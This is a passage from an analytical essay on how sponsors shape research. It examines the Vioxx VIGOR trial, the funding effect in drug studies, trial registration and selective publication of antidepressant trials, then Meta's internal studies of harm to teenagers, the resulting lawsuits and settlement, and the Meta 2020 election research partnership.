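Naproxen was a sensible comparator for studying effects on the stomach, but it made the heart attacks hard to interpret. A trial of two drugs shows only the difference between them. Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and only a group that took neither drug could have settled which. VIGOR understandably had no such group, since it would be hard to ask people with painful arthritis to spend most of a year on a placebo.

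The article favored the explanation that suited Merck, that naproxen might have a "coronary protective effect". It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen (0.5) but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, giving the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx (0.2) and describing heart attacks as "less common in the naproxen group". In the same data, heart attacks were more than four times as common on Vioxx. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, a severe critique of Merck, the FDA and the journal, Berman (2021) finds no good reason for the reversal and argues that a careful editor would have caught it.

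The theory about naproxen had some basis, because naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump together and Vioxx does not. Bombardier and colleagues wrote in their methods section that this was why they had independent committees count heart and circulation problems. But an FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two drugs, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of them. There were so few heart attacks that the data were also compatible with a much smaller difference, so both sides could still argue their case.

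Merck had also stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Three more patients, all on Vioxx, had heart attacks after the earlier date. The journal's editors calculated in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that including these patients raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. A memorandum disclosed in litigation showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that other data on heart problems had been deleted from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

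The authors refused to issue a correction. Claire Bombardier told CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that Merck had set the earlier date before the three heart attacks happened, to leave time to review each case. She said the extra cases did not change the results. Merck replied that it had disclosed the extra cases to the FDA in 2000 and presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*.

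Bombardier has a point about the headline figure, because the relative risk would still have rounded to 0.2 with the three omitted heart attacks included. The omission mattered more for the article's reassuring claim that heart attack rates did not differ significantly among the 96% of patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin. Those patients had 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen in the published data, and 12 and 4 in the full data. The difference in the full data still falls just short of significance, but a doctor would find it harder to ignore. Even if Merck chose the dates innocently, the trial collected evidence of the drug's benefit for a month longer than evidence of its harm.

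The heart attacks were only part of the evidence. CMAJ reports that four months before publication, Merck had internally counted 47 cases involving blood clots in the Vioxx group and 20 in the naproxen group.

A trial with a placebo group eventually settled whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Merck was testing the drug's ability to prevent growths in the colon, and 3.5% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo, according to Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*. Because the comparison was with a placebo, the difference could not be attributed to another drug protecting the comparison group. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when the drug was earning more than $2.5 billion a year.

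The FDA had the full VIGOR data more than three years before that, and anyone could find them in the documents it released in 2001, but access alone did not correct the record. The journal's editors also knew of the extra heart attacks in 2001, but until late 2005 they assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include. The journal had its own financial interest in the article, having sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000.

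Like VIGOR, a trial of the rival painkiller celecoxib had a cut-off that favored the drug. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, recounts that the published article credited celecoxib with fewer ulcers after six months, when its authors already had twelve months of data that showed no advantage.

### How large is the funding effect?

Companies sponsored VIGOR and all the trials in the antidepressant study, so neither can show whether company-funded trials reach better results than other trials. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared the two groups. One of those colleagues was Lisa Bero, who had co-written the study of passive-smoking reviews. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

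Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) found a moderate but consistent funding effect. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other trials found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

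This is much smaller than the sevenfold difference in the passive-smoking reviews, probably because someone writing a review has more freedom than someone running a trial, who has to count what happens to the patients.

The estimate for harms, which matters most for safety research, is the least certain. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favorable results on harms, but this figure is based on only four papers. Its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could be large, absent or reversed.

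Drug companies can reasonably answer that they test more promising drugs, whereas a university may test one that is unlikely to work, and that they can afford to run trials well. These differences could explain the ratios without any bias.

In a Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups, how they kept track of them, or in several other standard checks of quality. Sponsored studies were more likely to have good blinding, meaning that patients and doctors did not know who was getting which treatment. This makes their more favorable results harder to explain, because good blinding prevents wishful thinking and should, if anything, make a drug look less impressive. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the difference in results.

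The claim that companies test better drugs is harder to dismiss and may well explain part of the ratio. But it cannot explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). It also cannot explain Turner's findings, because the FDA and the journals were describing the same trials of the same drugs.

Standard checklists for trial quality probably miss much of the bias because they don't usually cover whether the comparator was the most informative one, or whether the researchers counted harms for as long as benefits. VIGOR would have done well on such a checklist because it was large, randomized and double-blind, and independent committees judged its outcomes.

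*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in more recent trials. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because doctors tend to cite successful trials.

### Registration and the duty to report results

The main remedy for selective publication is trial registration, the medical form of preregistration. Each registered trial has a public entry that names its primary outcome, so anyone can check whether the trial was published and whether the primary outcome changed.

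The United States opened a public database of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Companies want their successes in leading journals but can't know at the start which trials will succeed, so the safest course is to register them all. Registrations rose by 73% in five months in 2005.

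Registration shows that a trial exists but not what it found. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required researchers to register many trials and post their basic results in the same database, whether or not a journal published them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the antidepressant study with four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, to see whether reporting had improved (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022). The agency's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Half of the trials were positive, as before, and journals had published all 15. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, journals had reported 7 (47%) accurately, up from 11% of those for the older drugs, and 6 remained unpublished.

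The other two trials, both of desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), appeared in a single article that made them look like a success, although the FDA had judged both negative. The article pooled their patients and handled dropouts differently from the protocol, which made the combined result significant. Under the protocol's method, the pooled effect would have been just 0.10, which was not significant. The article did not disclose that the individual trials had failed until the fifth page of the results.

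Journal articles also inflated effect sizes less for the newer drugs, reporting an average of 0.29, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data. This gap was half the earlier one and disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Some of the improvement may reflect larger trials rather than more honest reporting, because the newer trials were about three times as large, and large trials leave less room for exaggeration. Trial size less easily explains why journals reported more of the failures.

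All the remaining problems involved two of the four drugs. Vilazodone (Viibryd) was the more striking case. It succeeded in two trials and failed in five, but only the two successes were published in journals, which raised its apparent effect from 0.16 to 0.28.

The paper's list of trials gives a registry number for 22 of the 30. All 22 were published, though two appeared only in the misleading joint article. Of the eight without a number, six were never published. This fits the idea that companies find it harder to leave a registered trial unpublished, but it doesn't prove it, since five of those six were trials of vilazodone and the unregistered trials may simply have been older.

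Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have pushed antidepressant makers in the same direction anyway.

Evidence from heart medicine suggests that registering trials changes their results as well as their publication. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) of those published later, as summarized in The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015).

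Registration fitted the decline better than the other explanations Kaplan and Irvin tested. Neither a fall in industry sponsorship nor more frequent comparison with active drugs easily explained it, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Increased over Time*. Publication bias did not explain it either, since researchers had published 88% of the trials, as The BMJ (2015) reported. This suggests that researchers used to have more freedom to choose the main outcome after seeing the data.

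But trials from different periods can differ in many other ways. Treatment for heart disease may have improved so much by 2000 that new drugs had less left to add. The antidepressant trials offer a rough check. The FDA judged about half of them positive in both periods. One would expect this if fixing the outcome in advance explains the drop in positive heart trials, because the FDA required it for the antidepressant trials in both periods.

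These heart trials also had a public funder. If registration did cause the decline, then scientists without a product to sell had also been giving themselves too much freedom, and registration, a remedy for company bias, corrected a wider problem.

Compliance has been weak. By January 2022, more than $5 billion in fines had built up under the 2007 law, and the government had not collected them. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a lack of political will. They add that many journals that claim to require registration still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all.

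Trial data have also been publicly available less often than trial plans. Among 409 industry-funded trials in the study of highly cited work from 2019 to 2022, the full protocol was available for 359 and the statistical plan for 336, but the data were publicly available for only 5. For the other 404, the data were either unavailable or accessible by some other route.

Turner and colleagues favor a more radical remedy called Registered Reports. Before anyone knows a study's results, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study, so neither the authors nor the editors can base their choices on the results. More than 300 journals offered Registered Reports by late 2021, but few leading medical journals did.

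### Why these remedies were possible in medicine

Turner could count the trials missing from journals because the FDA already had them. A public registry alone would not have been enough, since companies had registered few of the older trials. The FDA also had the protocols and raw data, so it could tell when a company had changed a trial's main outcome as well as when a trial had gone unpublished.

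The FDA has this information because the law bars a company from selling a drug until the agency approves it. A company that wants to make billions of dollars from a drug therefore has a strong reason to hand over its failed trials as well as its successful ones. Without this power, the agency would have to rely on goodwill or fines, and the record of the 2007 law suggests that fines don't work well when they go uncollected.

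Even so, the FDA's files are incomplete. They are most complete for trials that companies ran to win approval, so harms that appear after years of use, or in patients whom those trials excluded, are easier to miss. Both antidepressant studies looked only at whether the drugs worked. The files were also hard for outsiders to use. Turner's first comparison came out twenty years after the FDA approved Prozac in December 1987.

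Drug trials are also hard to hide. VIGOR took place at 301 centers in 22 countries, and an ethics committee at each center had to approve it, so thousands of people outside Merck knew about it. A technology company can run an experiment on its users, or test a model on its own computers, without anyone outside the company knowing that a result exists.

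## Meta's internal studies of harm to its users

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and studies how they affect their users. Outsiders know about some of this research because an employee leaked documents in 2021 and because families, school districts and states sued Meta. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states' case relied heavily on Meta's internal research. The states obtained it through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents.

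Much of this record consists of allegations from briefs in which the plaintiffs' lawyers chose what to quote. Some of it is sworn testimony, which can still be wrong. Very little of it is a finding by a judge or jury.

### Project Mercury

In 2019 Meta began research, code-named Project Mercury, on how its apps affect well-being, political polarization, news reading and social life. The following year its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

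The public learned of this research in November 2025 from a brief by lawyers for school districts that are suing Meta. The brief quotes internal documents on the results and alleges that Meta then called off further work, published nothing and privately dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The documents were still secret at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

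The brief also quotes two staff messages. In one, a researcher insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and added an unhappy face. In the other, an employee asked whether, if the results were bad and Meta didn't publish them but they leaked, it would look like "tobacco companies doing research and knowing cigs were bad". The full wording, in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), makes the second message less damning than it first sounds, because the employee was asking about a possibility, perhaps before the results were in, and was worried at least partly about appearances. The message still suggests that staff already thought Meta might withhold a bad result.

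According to the brief, Meta also lied to Congress by saying that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. This allegation is weaker than the rest because a study of people who gave up Facebook for a week doesn't measure what Instagram does to teenage girls. Meta's answer may have been literally true, but it would have been more helpful to mention the study.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was a pilot for a larger project. He said that Meta stopped the project because the pilot failed to remove expectation effects, which are changes that people report because they expect them.

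This fits what Meta allegedly wrote at the time. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, so "existing media narrative" could be a less technical name for the same problem. This suggests that Meta did not invent the objection for the lawsuit. Still, outsiders can't tell whether Meta would also have stopped the project if people had felt worse without Facebook. A preregistered definition of a failed pilot would help settle that.

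### Could expectations explain the result?

Drug trials deal with expectation effects by giving some patients a placebo, but researchers cannot do this in a study of quitting Facebook because participants know whether they have quit.

Stone said Mercury showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after quitting. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that expectations caused the improvement. People allergic to peanuts tend to believe that peanuts are bad for them, and they do feel better when they stop eating them. If Facebook does harm some users, those users are probably more likely than others to have noticed.

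Stone also pointed out that published studies had found the same effect as Mercury. The two most informative come from a team of economists and other researchers led by Hunt Allcott. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited roughly 1,700 American adults who were willing to give up Facebook for four weeks if paid about $100. They randomly chose some of them to do so before the 2018 midterm elections.

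*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) describes two much larger experiments that academics ran with Meta before the 2020 election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. In each experiment, some users left the app for six weeks, and the comparison group left for only the first week.

| Experiment | App | Time off the app | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) | Share of the comparison group that the average quitter outscored |
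|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Facebook | 4 weeks, against none | 0.09 | about 54% |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Facebook | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.06 | about 52% |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.04 | about 52% |

If quitting made no difference, the last column would show 50%. Its percentages are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. The measures also differ slightly, since the 2020 index covers several aspects of well-being and the 2025 index covers happiness, depression and anxiety.

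These experiments found an effect in the same direction as Mercury did, so Mercury's result is unlikely to be a fluke. But they don't refute Meta's objection, because their participants also knew whether they had quit. The expectations of a few participants could produce an effect this small. If one quitter in seventeen reported feeling a standard deviation better only because they expected to, and nobody else changed, the average would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations.

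When researchers in the 2020 experiment asked people by text message how they felt at that moment, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This could happen if people's general opinion of their lives had improved more than their daily experience. However, in the weeks after the experiment, people who had quit used Facebook's mobile app about 23% less than the comparison group. Expectations alone would not easily explain that, but a broken habit could.

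The published results are also a reason to be careful with Mercury. News reports of the brief don't give the size of the study or of its effects. If it compared 200 people who quit with 200 who did not, a measured effect would have had to be about 0.2 standard deviations to reach significance, more than twice the largest effect in the table. As with small drug trials, a significant result from a study of that size would almost certainly be an overestimate.

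These results don't show that the harm is trivial. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could also arise if 3% of people improved by two standard deviations and everyone else stayed the same. The effect on Instagram users seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory. All the participants were adults, while the lawsuits are mostly about children.

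Meta had a respectable scientific reason to doubt its pilot, but a much weaker reason to keep it private. Allcott and colleagues published their study despite the same problem, and readers could take that into account.

Meta was also in a better position than anyone else to solve the problem, because it can change what people see without telling them, so they have little expectation of an effect. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of posts shown to 689,003 users and found a tiny effect on the words they used in their own posts. The public was furious when the company published the study in 2014, because the users had not knowingly agreed to take part. The reaction probably made the company wary of running such experiments and of publishing them.

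### A finding with a price

The commercial interest is easier to see in Project Daisy, a 2020 experiment that hid like counts on Instagram posts. Meta ran it after research suggested that getting fewer likes was associated with worse mental health for some teenagers, particularly girls. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that Meta has long called the results inconclusive. But the states presented evidence that Meta had estimated that hiding likes would cut its advertising revenue by 1%. They allege that Meta then declined to hide likes by default.

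One percent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2020 was more than $800 million. The results may really have been inconclusive, but a company that stands to lose that much will naturally ask for stronger evidence before acting on a finding of harm than before accepting a finding of no harm. This can happen even if the company reports all its results accurately.

### After Frances Haugen's leak

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. One internal slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The stories led several states to investigate Meta and eventually sue it, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

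Meta complained, with some justification, that the press had misread the research. The one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. It came from asking them whether Instagram made those problems worse, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Meta added that the survey covered twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on the other eleven, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. However, Meta's own staff had written the misleading sentence for their colleagues.

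In 2026, a Meta data analyst drew a broader lesson from the leak, telling jurors in Tennessee that the company should not release its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The worry is sincere enough, but secrecy makes the problem worse, because the public sees only the passages that a leaker or a plaintiff's lawyer picked out. If a company published its studies in full, anyone could correct a bad summary.

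After the leak, Meta sharply curtailed its internal research and the data it shared, according to Platformer. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about research on Meta's virtual reality headsets. The employees claimed that company lawyers discouraged researchers from collecting data that might show children using the headsets or coming to harm. They also said that Meta tightened its rules on sensitive research topics, including children, within weeks of Haugen's disclosures. The new rules allegedly suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the discussions, or describe findings more vaguely. Tobacco companies also used lawyers to manage research, though they went much further.

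Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, repeated the main claims before a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes.

Meta called the account a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022, and that privacy rules require companies to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's verified consent. The legal point is serious, but it doesn't explain why researchers couldn't keep an anonymous record that a child had reported abuse. The number of studies also doesn't show whether lawyers had steered researchers away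 from awkward questions.

Lawyers may also have limited what Meta's own executives learned. At a federal trial in August 2026, the states showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained about lawyers redacting safety information before it went to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram (MLex, 2026). Mosseri defended the company's commitment to transparency. The chat is evidence that employees believed important information was not reaching him, but judging whether they were right would require seeing what the lawyers removed.

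George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, gave related testimony at the same trial. Only 0.165% of teenagers, about one in 600, turned on Instagram's optional prompt to take a break after long scrolling. When Volichenko raised this, a manager allegedly replied that the low figures didn't matter because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". If this one employee's memory of the conversation is accurate, the company cared more about having the team than about knowing whether its work was effective.

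### Why not knowing can pay

Research leaves a record that plaintiffs can find, and courts usually punish a company more severely if it knew about a harm. A company can therefore save money by not studying whether its products cause harm, even if it would have acted on the findings.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a feature harms teenagers. If it does, lawsuits will cost the company $100 million if it never studied the feature, and $500 million if it knew of the harm and kept the feature anyway. Removing the feature would cost $200 million in lost sales. A company that does no study expects to lose $50 million (0.5 × $100 million). A company that acts responsibly by running a reliable study will remove the feature if it turns out to be harmful, so it expects to lose $100 million (0.5 × $200 million), twice as much.

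Now suppose that the law requires companies to test such features, and that courts make a company pay $600 million for a harm it failed to look for. Without a study, the company can keep the feature and expect to pay $300 million, or remove it as a precaution and lose $200 million. Running the study still costs it only $100 million on average, so the company is now better off running it. Drug regulation gives companies a similar reason to run tests.

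The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. For services aimed at a general audience, the duty applies only when the company has actual knowledge that a user is that young. A researcher who discovers thousands of 11-year-olds on Instagram therefore creates a legal problem for Meta that, at least on paper, did not exist before. The states alleged in their complaint, quoted by Platformer, that Meta's researchers took "pains to avoid uncovering Instagram's under-13 users through their studies". They also alleged that Meta knew about millions of such users anyway.

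According to Insurance Journal, the school districts' brief makes less detailed allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat than against Meta. Those companies may have behaved better, but the same incentive may also have led them to study their users less or write less down. In that case, Meta faces more detailed allegations because it studied its users more or kept more records.

Not doing research also carries legal risks, because courts can hold a company responsible for a danger it should have known about, and jurors may not like a company that never checked. Research can also help in court, and Stone cited a decade of it in Meta's defense. A company therefore has reason to do some research, but to prefer studies that show concern without measuring how much harm its product does. Carrier Management (2023) describes an earlier filing alleging that Meta had cut the funding of its mental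 health team.

### The campaign against Jonathan Haidt

According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, documents that became public in October 2026 show that Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt. Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. According to the same documents, Meta also rejected proposals from its own staff to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health.

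The plan doesn't show that any academic criticized Haidt because of Meta. Several psychologists had argued, for reasons of their own, that Haidt's evidence was too weak to support such strong conclusions. Meta could have pursued its goal simply by publicizing their criticism, as the tobacco industry did with studies that suited it. The plan is unfair to these critics, because readers who learn of it may suspect honest scientists of working for Meta.

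Meta is entitled to think that its critic Haidt is wrong, and wanting to rebut him is normal. But good evidence would have been the best rebuttal, and few organizations were better placed than Meta to produce it.

### What the courts have decided

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the jurors did not find Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible. The jurors had also seen many of Meta's internal documents. *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative* (Dinzeo, 2026) quotes Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, calling the company a "black box" on the witness stand. The verdict concerns one teenager and doesn't establish how often social media harms teenagers or how large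 the average effect is.

Also in March, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta after finding that it had broken the state's consumer protection law. In August a judge ordered the company to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. Consumer protection cases are more relevant to honest reporting because they depend partly on whether a company misled the public about its product.

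In the largest case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in August 2026. Meta settled less than ten days later, so the case ended without a finding. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, but denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

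Spread over ten years, the full $17.1 billion comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. That is close to the 1% of advertising revenue that Meta allegedly expected to lose by hiding likes. The settlement now requires Meta to hide likes for teenagers by default, more than six years after it ran Project Daisy.

### The research foundation and the auditor

The settlement also sets up an independent foundation for research on social media and teenagers' well-being, which is meant to make outsiders less dependent on Meta's own account of its products. Meta (2026) says it will give the foundation data from users who consent. This could be a real improvement, because a company can't shelve a study it doesn't control. Platformer cautions that it isn't yet clear how much freedom the researchers will have.

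Requiring consent is right for such personal data, but it can distort the results. Suppose that Instagram seriously harms 10% of teenagers, and that 20% of those harmed agree to share their data, compared with 40% of the others. Only about 5% of the teenagers in the foundation's data would then be seriously harmed, half the true share. If Meta gives researchers totals for all users, they can correct for some differences between people who consent and people who don't, such as age and time spent on the app, but they can't easily correct for differences that nobody has measured.

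Access to data is also less useful than being able to run experiments. Researchers might find from records that unhappy teenagers spend more time on Instagram, but that could be because unhappiness makes them scroll more. In its announcement, Meta mentioned sharing data but not letting the foundation test changes to the apps.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by the states and Meta, will check whether Meta keeps its promises. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages. The auditor can also take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*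 (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect.

Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, welcomed the audits but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents could not judge for themselves how likely the apps are to put their child in contact with dangerous adults. Scientists could not check Meta's public statements against the reports, the way Turner and colleagues checked journal articles against the FDA's files.

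The states could publish the reports' main figures, such as how many teenagers received unwanted sexual messages, and leave out details that may be worth keeping private. The reports may describe weaknesses that predators could exploit, and Meta's staff may speak more freely to an auditor if their words won't appear in a later lawsuit.

The auditor will mainly check compliance, and Meta could comply with every term while teenagers continue to be harmed. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, argues that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience. The audits will run for five years, while most of the settlement's terms last ten. Neither Meta's announcement nor Bansal and Hendrix's account of the terms mentions any duty to publish the company's own studies, so Meta could keep future studies private, as it did with Project Mercury.

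## University researchers who rely on platform data and money

Professors who study social media often depend on the companies for data, money, or permission to run experiments, though most readers would trust a professor's study of Facebook more than one by Facebook's own staff. In the best-documented example, Meta and a group of academics jointly ran a set of studies on how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election.

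### How the election project worked

Meta's researchers started the project by approaching two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended both to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics.

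The rules gave the academics a lot of power over the studies. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. They proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta could not block a finding, and the lead academic authors made the final decisions on the analysis and the text. The team also preregistered its plans. Nick Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that preregistration would let people check that the team "didn't hide any of the results".

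Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's official observer, or rapporteur. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) questioned Wagner about his verdict that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but the project was not a model for others. The academics had been independent, but it was "independence by permission".

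Wagner told Hendrix that the team came from scholars already connected with Social Science One, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance, although some were longtime critics of the company. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, but they could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it. Some wanted to design and test new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta refused. The project could therefore show what happened when people lost an existing feature, but not whether a better design would do less harm.

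Meta's staff also knew much more about the data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

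Meta's staff also influenced the order of publication. They recommended finishing the experiments on the platforms first, and they had told Wagner that they expected those experiments to show the smallest effects. Experiments are quicker to analyze, which was a good practical reason to start with them, and the academics agreed. But as a result, the first headlines, in July 2023, were mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's politics. A company can benefit from what comes out first even if it has promised to publish everything. The team planned 17 papers, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists only six up to December 2024.

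Clegg wrote that the first papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. Some of the project's academics and officials at *Science* also disputed Clegg's account, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Meta seems to have kept its promise not to block results. The team later reported that people felt slightly better after leaving Meta's apps, a finding unfavorable to the company. Other later results were more favorable. For example, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found no detectable effect of removing political ads on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

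Documents from another project show how broadly a company can use its power to reject a study design for legal reasons. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes Meta researchers who complained that the company's lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" a study of young people that Meta was running with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only "social support/positive outcomes". They also understood that the lawyers would not approve any longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time and is the natural way to look for harm that develops slowly.

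Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science and a leading critic of the industry's influence, selected these quotations. They include the researchers' side of the argument but not the lawyers' answers, and they do not show that Meta used its legal veto this way in the election project.

### Sixty-three emergency measures

One of the project's first papers compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm orders, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. According to UT Austin's summary, people with the newest-first feed saw more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content, and their political attitudes hardly changed. The algorithm appeared to be protecting people from misinformation.

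But Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory posts around the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published paper did not mention these measures.

The public knows little about most of these measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some demoted posts that software rated as likely hate speech or incitement. Others demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, or publishers with low news-quality ratings. Meta withdrew several of the measures within weeks of the election and restored some after the attack on the Capitol on January 6,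 2021.

Facebook can push a post down only in a feed that it ranks, so these measures would have cleaned up the algorithmic feed and left the newest-first feed much as it was. The experiment therefore partly compared the newest-first feed with an unusually clean version of the algorithmic feed. This could also have affected the results on attitudes. If the cleaner feed made people calmer, the experiment could have missed a benefit of the newest-first feed over the ordinary algorithmic feed.

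The original paper found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

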